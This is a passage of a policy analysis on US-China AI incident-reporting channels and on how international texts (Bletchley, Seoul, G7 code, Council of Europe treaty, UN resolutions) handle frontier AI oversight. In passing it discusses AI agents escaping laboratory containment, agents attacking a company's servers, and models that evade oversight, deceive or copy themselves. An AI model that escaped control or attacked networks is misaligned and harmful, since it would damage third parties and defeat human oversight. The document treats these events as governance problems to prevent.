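The message could be short, covering when the agent escaped, which network it entered, what traces it left, whether the laboratory had stopped it, and whom to call. The hospital could then find the damage and close the gap without the laboratory having to reveal how its model works. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of this kind, but warned that distrust could get in the way.

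The greatest benefit would be to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He argues that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for when to send a warning and no common understanding of how to respond to one. Armed forces own their missiles and know where they are, but a private company may own an escaped AI agent, and its home government may learn of the escape only after the other country does.

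China would also have to decide whether to believe the warning. A government whose spies had been caught inside a foreign network could use the channel to falsely blame a runaway agent. The laboratory's logs might show what happened, but they could contain commercial secrets, and the September texts don't require either side to share them.

The channel would be even less useful if the agent ran on a Chinese open-weight model and belonged to a research team in a third country. Neither the model's developer nor the Chinese government would necessarily know the agent existed.

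Even after a successful alert, the September texts would not determine whether the laboratory should have connected the agent to the internet, who investigates, who pays for the damage, or whether the laboratory must stop its tests. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. By 17 November, neither government had announced who would staff the channel.

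Some people in China want to fill these gaps. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a state-media account, that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to make progress on specific problems in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Yuyuan Tantian suggested that they first define "major risk" and decide which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They could then agree which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a country failed to report. Agreeing on consequences for failing to report would be the hardest step, because it would turn a promise to talk into an enforceable duty.

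Jerry McNerney, a California state senator also interviewed for the account, suggested that California could begin cooperating with China while the federal government moved more slowly. That could improve the flow of information from laboratories, since many are in California, but the state could not speak for the American armed forces or intelligence agencies in a crisis.

### How chip controls and cooperation coexist

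On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier, remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He added that few Chinese orders had come in, which is consistent with the report that Beijing was holding back approval for imports.

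Two rivals can tighten chip controls and still agree to warn each other because the two policies affect different things. Chips help determine which country leads in AI. A warning has very little effect on that lead, and the sender gives up little by issuing one, but it may stop a crisis that would hurt both countries. Bessent made a similar distinction about the military understanding, which he said had "nothing to do with competition".

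The two countries still blame each other. Bessent said the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Xi told Trump in September that they should each use their countries' strengths instead of guarding against each other. Before the Washington summit, Chinese state media and commentators said the United States wanted talks because it feared China was winning, according to Asia Times (2026). They also expected further American controls to make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

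Chip controls are an obstacle to deeper cooperation. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escaped from a data centre in Southeast Asia where the company was renting restricted American chips. Reporting the incident would reveal where the company got its computing power, and the United States might respond by cutting off that access. The company would have good reason to keep quiet, and so might its government.

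Exchanging test methods is even harder. An American official might worry that a good test would show Chinese developers which capabilities to build. A Chinese official might suspect that American concern about safety was an excuse to slow China down, particularly if Washington announced new chip controls the same week.

A trade dispute could also interrupt the dialogue, because the two sides began it under their trade mechanism. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). China has suspended talks with the United States before, halting those on nuclear arms control in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

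### Optimists and sceptics

Optimists value working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms more than the current promises. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that these could make the relationship less dependent on two leaders. That would help, since Trump's account of what he wants from China on AI changed between September and November. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) had already called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising."

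Specialists in DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were more cautious about the channels announced that month, and the forum's introduction calls their promise "uncertain". The history of military hotlines supports this caution. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. A channel for AI incidents could also go unanswered in a crisis, when it is most needed.

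So far, the public record supports the sceptics. The two governments have announced a channel but no definition of an incident, and have described the military understanding only in general terms or not at all. They may have made more progress in private, and crisis contacts often work better without publicity. But companies need to know which incidents to report to their own governments, so the two governments would have to disclose at least that part of the system.

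### What developers should do before release

In the 24 November Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) calls the September agreement a good first step. Because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, but sees American policy as an obstacle.

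The proposal goes further than Bessent's offer to exchange best practices because it concerns what developers must do. China's compulsory tests mostly cover harmful content and American tests are voluntary, so both countries would need new domestic rules to adopt a shared requirement.

The United States and China could start with a smaller commitment, in which each government required its own developers to run certain tests and confirmed to the other government that they had done so. Neither would have to admit foreign inspectors or reveal the results. Each would have to trust the other's confirmation, but it could run its own tests on any model that the other's developers later published with open weights.

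The agent in the Guangdong example escaped before release, so the two governments would also need to discuss how developers contain agents during training and testing, including when an agent may use the internet and who can shut it down. Both have reason to want such rules, because the next escaped agent could enter either country's networks.

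## How do the positions of international forums compare?

Most governments have no bilateral channel on AI with the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, so they deal with them mainly in larger forums. Since 2023, these forums have produced a declaration, code or resolution every few months. How much each document helps with the oversight of frontier models depends on who accepted it, whether it binds them, and what it sets out for developers, governments and outside bodies to do.

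Much of the difference between the forums' positions is in the verbs they use. A government that "recognises" a danger has not promised to do anything about it, and one that "encourages" testing has only approved of others doing it. "Should" sets a standard, so others can see when a company fails to meet it. "Shall", in a treaty, creates a legal duty, though a phrase such as "where appropriate" can leave most of the decision to the government concerned.

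| Text | Who accepted it | Binding? | Developers | Governments | Outside bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No | Have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety; "encouraged" to be transparent | "Resolve" to support research and build their own policies | Scientists share evidence |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | No | Reduce severe risks | Work on risk thresholds | Safety institutes cooperate |
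| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China but not the US or UK | No | Nothing new | Widen access, limit market concentration | No power to check developers |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No | Voluntary measures | Spread the benefits of AI | No power to check developers |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | The G7 | No | "Should" test, report and secure their models | Apply the code in their own ways | Outsiders help with tests; the OECD publishes companies' answers |
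| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signatories include the EU, UK, US, Canada and Japan | Yes, after ratification and entry into force | No direct duties | "Shall" manage risks and set up oversight | Members review one another's reports |
| BRICS statement, 2025 | BRICS leaders | No | Follow national law | Regulate as they see fit | The UN has the central role, without powers of inspection |
| UN resolution of March 2024 | All 193 members, without a vote | No | "Called upon" to stop uses that pose undue risks to human rights | "Encouraged" to support testing before deployment | None |
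| UN resolution of August 2025 | All 193 members, without a vote | Only within the UN | None | Take part in an annual dialogue | A scientific panel reports but does not prescribe |

### The summits grew and asked for less

Britain kept the Bletchley summit of November 2023 small. The 29 signatories of its declaration included the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya, but not Russia. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and said developers had a special responsibility to test and evaluate their systems. In the operative sentence, however, they only "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Governments left themselves free to regulate differently.

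In Seoul the following May, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed one declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China attended the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement. That statement was more specific than anything agreed at Bletchley, and described a model that evades human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission. Ministers also agreed to work on thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and to have proposals ready for the next summit. Companies made the firmest commitments at the summit, separately from the governments.

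The Paris summit of February 2025 set no such thresholds. France had widened the agenda to jobs, energy use, market concentration and access for poorer countries, and in the summit's statement, signatories only "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. China and India signed it. The United States refused because it feared excessive regulation, and Britain refused because it thought the statement did not address security adequately.

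Both countries signed again in New Delhi a year later, along with China. Kratsios had told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but the declaration was largely compatible with that position. It concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI and relies on voluntary measures for security. No signatory has to test a model, report an incident or ask its developers to do so.

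### The G7 code and the OECD's questionnaire

The G7's code of conduct, from October 2023, is addressed to "organizations developing advanced AI systems" and lists 11 actions for them. Developers should look for risks before and after release, using outside testers as well as their own. They should publish their models' capabilities and limitations, share information about incidents and protect model weights. They "should not" develop or deploy a system that poses substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. However, the code doesn't define "substantial", and each government may apply it in its own way.

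Such a code has little effect unless others can tell who follows it, so the OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies describe in their own words how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Readers can use the answers to compare companies, but the OECD does not verify them.

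Political support for this process may be fading. Officials updated the framework in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts from Évian the following month did not mention it, according to Tanner and colleagues. The leaders adopted nine declarations, which were quite specific on some topics. On children, for example, they agreed on coordinated measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material and on AI systems suited to the user's age. They also discussed sharing information about AI incidents.

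The OECD's AI principles have more supporters than the G7 code but are less detailed. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm, though only "as appropriate". The G20 based its AI principles on the original 2019 version.

### What "shall" means in the Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated their convention with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Japan, Mexico and Argentina. It is the only text in the table that mostly uses the word "shall". Each party must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each must also have an independent and impartial mechanism to oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining.

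These duties are weaker than they first appear. They fall on states, and each state can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". National rules must require testing before first use only "where appropriate". For the most dangerous uses, a party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban", so a government that considered a ban and decided against it would have met its obligation.

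The convention also largely exempts research on systems not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Lawyers could argue about whether that exception covers the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because an attack on a company's servers is harmful but does not necessarily violate anyone's human rights.

These duties take effect only after five signatories ratify the convention, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after the convention opened for signature in September 2024, too few had ratified it. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but ratification would now need the help of an administration that opposes global governance of AI.

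### BRICS puts sovereignty first

BRICS began as a group of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and has since added countries such as Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. When its leaders met in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, they adopted a main declaration and a separate statement on AI. In the main declaration, they say that AI governance should reduce risks and serve the needs of all countries, "with the United Nations at its core". They also want it to respect national laws and help developing countries build their own capacity.

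The statement contains no thresholds, mandatory tests or deadlines for reporting incidents. China, with several frontier developers, and Ethiopia, with none, could both accept it without changing any law. It also placed few limits on members' other diplomacy. India and the Emirates have since worked with the United States on supply chains, and the Emirates signed the September 2026 appeal for mandatory testing.

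### What the UN agreed by consensus

The American-led resolution of March 2024 had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to the British newspaper Morning Star. A Chinese resolution on capacity-building followed on 1 July. Both were adopted without a vote. The American resolution calls on states and others to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. It also encourages measures to identify, test for and reduce risks during development and before deployment.

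In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for both bodies. No more than two of the panel's 40 members may share a nationality or affiliation. The panel produces one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The dialogue meets annually for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Neither body may deal with military AI.

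In its strongest language, the resolution "requires" candidates for the scientific panel to disclose all their conflicts of interest, and to keep doing so once appointed. The panel's critics wanted these disclosures published, but the resolution doesn't require that. It calls only for voluntary contributions from companies and other donors, with the amounts made public "in the interest of full transparency". It doesn't require governments to regulate developers, or developers to give the panel anything.

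The developing countries and the EU emphasized different things. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 (the main bloc of developing countries) and China, said they had shown "considerable flexibility" but still expected strong capacity-building. Denmark, speaking for the EU, valued the panel's scientific independence and the place of companies and civil society in the dialogue. The Assembly adopted the draft without a vote, which shows only that no state objected strongly enough to request one.

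### The first Global Dialogue

El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe four themes: the opportunities of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. Guterres warned against letting the world "vibe-code" its future, a term for writing software by telling an AI roughly what you want and accepting the result. He asked for a child safety pledge, secure access to AI for developing countries, and data centres that run entirely on renewable energy by 2030.

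The European Commission's representative warned of a race to the bottom and called for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The American representative spoke about adoption, growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. They did not have to reconcile these positions, because the session produced a summary by the two chairs rather than a text that governments negotiated.

Negotiation comes with the second dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. Under the 2025 resolution, its chairs must consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Their conclusions will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. That review may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. Tanner and colleagues record a complaint that the two bodies have unequal mandates, since the panel has three years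 but the dialogue has only one more guaranteed meeting.

### Two meetings of the Security Council

The Security Council has 15 members and, unlike the General Assembly, can make decisions that bind every state. So far, its meetings on AI have consisted of speeches. The first of the two September meetings was an open debate in 2025 under South Korea's presidency, and much of it concerned weapons. Guterres called for a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, and Poland's president thought the Council could lead on rules for AI in armed conflict.

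African governments raised a different problem. According to the United Nations account, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for testing the technology. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework to limit the harm from the power of a few countries and companies. According to a United Nations transcript, Bengio said in the same debate that governments that don't trust each other would need technical ways to verify any agreement, as they had for nuclear weapons.

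The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the UN Security Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, had to explain why a body responsible for peace and security should discuss commercial software. According to the Center on International Cooperation's summary, France answered that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge in cyber operations, biology and chemistry that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

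France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the UN framework and create a global mechanism for governing AI, Xinhua reported. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, asked for transparency from AI companies and better defences against accidents. Kratsios replied for the United States that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause.

The outside speakers were more specific than most of the ministers. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (Reuters, 2026) reports that executives from three AI companies briefed the Council. Xinhua gives the speakers' proposals in more detail. Altman asked for common ways to measure what frontier models can do, and for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share new vulnerabilities. Bengio wanted one definition of an AI incident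 and one system for reporting incidents. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, alongside a system for states to assess frontier models and verify compliance.

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, pointed out after the 2025 debate that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945 and that AI changes faster than diplomats reach consensus. The veto is probably the greater obstacle, because the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, can each block any resolution that would regulate them.

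### What Russia wants

Russia has no developer at the frontier, and its position is mostly about who makes the rules. In September 2026 its deputy ambassador told the Council that reducing the risks of AI means first of all keeping it under human control. But the deputy ambassador added that each state should decide on those controls for itself, and that international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, Xinhua reported. An intergovernmental dialogue would sideline companies and civil society, although the 2025 resolution includes them in the Global Dialogue.

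Russia also doubts that the Security Council should handle the subject. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a report by a Russian legal news agency, presents Russia's argument that Western countries predominate on the Council and could use it to impose an approach that preserves their lead in AI. This argument is hard to accept as stated, because Russia can veto Council resolutions. Its objection makes more sense as a preference for the General Assembly, where the United States has no veto.

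Russia has been as unwilling as the United States to accept new international work on military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that both voted against a resolution on the subject, as did Burundi, Israel and North Korea. The American delegation objected that the resolution could lead to a global regime of "centralized control", a phrase Kratsios also uses about civilian AI.

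### The vote of November 2026

Two months after calling for consensus, Russia put an AI resolution to a vote in the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes all 193 members. The resolution divided members more deeply than any earlier UN text on civilian AI.

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, according to both Russian reports and the UN's press release, as summarised in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). EconoTimes gives 47 abstentions, while Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from Russian state media, gives 42. The higher number fits the attendance better because it brings the total to 183, the same as for a text on sand and dust storms at the same meeting. But a trade text that day also had 47 abstentions, so the figure could be a copying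 error.

According to Russia, the draft was meant to let governments review the first year of the panel and the dialogue. RAPSI reports that the draft affirms the UN's central coordinating role and calls for technology transfer, stronger digital sovereignty, and the protection of cultural and linguistic diversity. According to the UN's summary, it concerns non-military uses of AI in development. Neither account mentions compulsory tests, incident reports or any other duty for frontier developers.

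During the negotiations, other governments had complained that Russia was creating a parallel process, quoting selectively from the Geneva chairs' summary and giving too much attention to open-source technology. Russia says it removed the most contentious passages. The explanations that governments gave for their votes suggest that this was not enough:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, which was probably a reference to open source.
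- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussion had begun.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
- The United Kingdom said the vote itself showed that there was no consensus.
- Mexico voted in favour but wanted the panel's and the dialogue's existing mandates respected.
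- Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gave a different explanation. He said that some states had opposed both giving priority to developing countries and expressing concern about the concentration of technology in a few companies and states. The objections in the UN's summary concern procedure and neutrality between technologies. But governments often give procedural reasons for political decisions, so Chumakov may be partly right.

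His account does not explain the lukewarm support among developing countries. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so over 50 must have voted against, abstained or stayed away. The trade text won 134 votes at the same meeting. Few developing countries would disagree with Cuba's argument that they need a real part in creating AI and setting its rules, but many evidently did not want to make that point through this draft.

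The earlier votes show how the consensus wore away.

| Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI (proposed by the US) | No vote |
| July 2024 | Capacity-building (proposed by China) | No vote |
| August 2025 | Creating the panel and the dialogue | No vote |
| November 2025 | Digital technologies (Second Committee) | The US and Argentina against, Israel abstaining |
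| February 2026 | Appointing the panel's members | 117 to 2, the US and Paraguay against |
| November 2026 | Reviewing the panel and the dialogue (Second Committee) | 79 to 57 |

The November 2025 result comes from the UN General Assembly (2025) voting record. Before that vote, and again in February 2026, when AP (2026) reported a strong American objection to the panel, the United States disagreed with nearly every other country. In November 2026, the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland voted with the United States.

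The EU and its partners supported the panel and the dialogue in 2025 and still do, so their votes don't mean that they have adopted the American view of global governance. The 2025 resolution had already arranged for consultations between governments in 2027, and a new resolution in 2026 would have settled some of the language in advance. The EU and its partners voted to defend the earlier agreement against what they saw as an attempt to reopen it, while the United States objects to much of what that agreement created.

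The General Assembly was due to take up the draft in plenary in December. Even if it passes, the draft will not bind any state, but it would make the 2027 consultations harder, because the chairs will have to find common understandings among governments that have just voted against one another on the subject.

### A deadline for the next secretary-general

Guterres set a more ambitious target in the same week. On 23 November he called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

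A secretary-general can propose a framework but can't make governments negotiate one. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to pursue the idea. The timing is otherwise sensible, because the New York dialogue in May 2027 could produce a draft before the General Assembly session that is due to review the Global Digital Compact opens that September.

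The proposal would meet the most resistance over "independent oversight". If this means a scientific body that comments on what states and companies do, the UN nearly has one already, and governments could extend the panel's mandate. If it means inspectors who can examine a model, the United States has ruled them out, and neither China nor Russia has offered to admit any. Governments face some pressure to act quickly. According to EconoTimes, a Microsoft executive told the Security Council in late November that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack had fallen below 24 hours.

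### Do larger groups write weaker texts?

When more governments must accept a text, it tends to commit each of them to less, because any one of them can hold out for softer wording. This appears to have happened between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, when the number of signatories roughly tripled and the work on risk thresholds disappeared.

But other things changed at the same time. France and India wanted to talk about investment and access, and a US government that dislikes the word "safety" had replaced the one that supported the Seoul text. A smaller summit in New Delhi with the same host and American delegation would probably not have revived the thresholds. Bletchley and Seoul are a better comparison, because they were only about six months apart and nearly the same size. The Seoul ministers wrote the more precise text, but China did not sign it. This suggests that precision depends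 less on how many governments sign than on whether a particular powerful one has to.

Small groups can also be vague. BRICS has about a dozen members and set no specific duties for developers. The Paris Call, which began with six governments, promised outside testing only "where appropriate". In both cases the signatories wanted to display unity, and a precise text would have exposed their differences. BRICS includes governments with very different AI laws, and the Paris Call needed the agreement of the companies it addressed.

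Large groups of states have sometimes agreed on precise terms. All 193 UN members accepted exact rules for the scientific panel, including how many experts could come from one country. They could do so because the work fell to the UN and its scientists. Every state also accepted the American resolution of March 2024, which covers testing before deployment, because it only "encourages" such testing. The Council of Europe's treaty, negotiated by dozens of states, instead uses a binding "shall" but leaves each government to decide what is appropriate.

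So far, no international text on AI has combined wide membership, binding force and precise duties for frontier developers. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that such a combination is possible in arms control, with 193 members, binding rules and inspectors. But it took more than a decade to negotiate, and it banned weapons that most states had little wish to keep, whereas few governments are as willing to give up AI.

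The Security Council offers a quicker route. In 2004 its 15 members unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. Some states complained that the Council was acting as a world legislature. The narrow ban Amodei proposes on using AI to develop biological weapons would suit the same method. It would require states to act against people who misuse models, which the United States, China and Russia all say they want, without putting any country's developers under an international regulator. A duty to test models before release would be much harder to pass, because it would apply first to companies in two of the countries that hold a veto.
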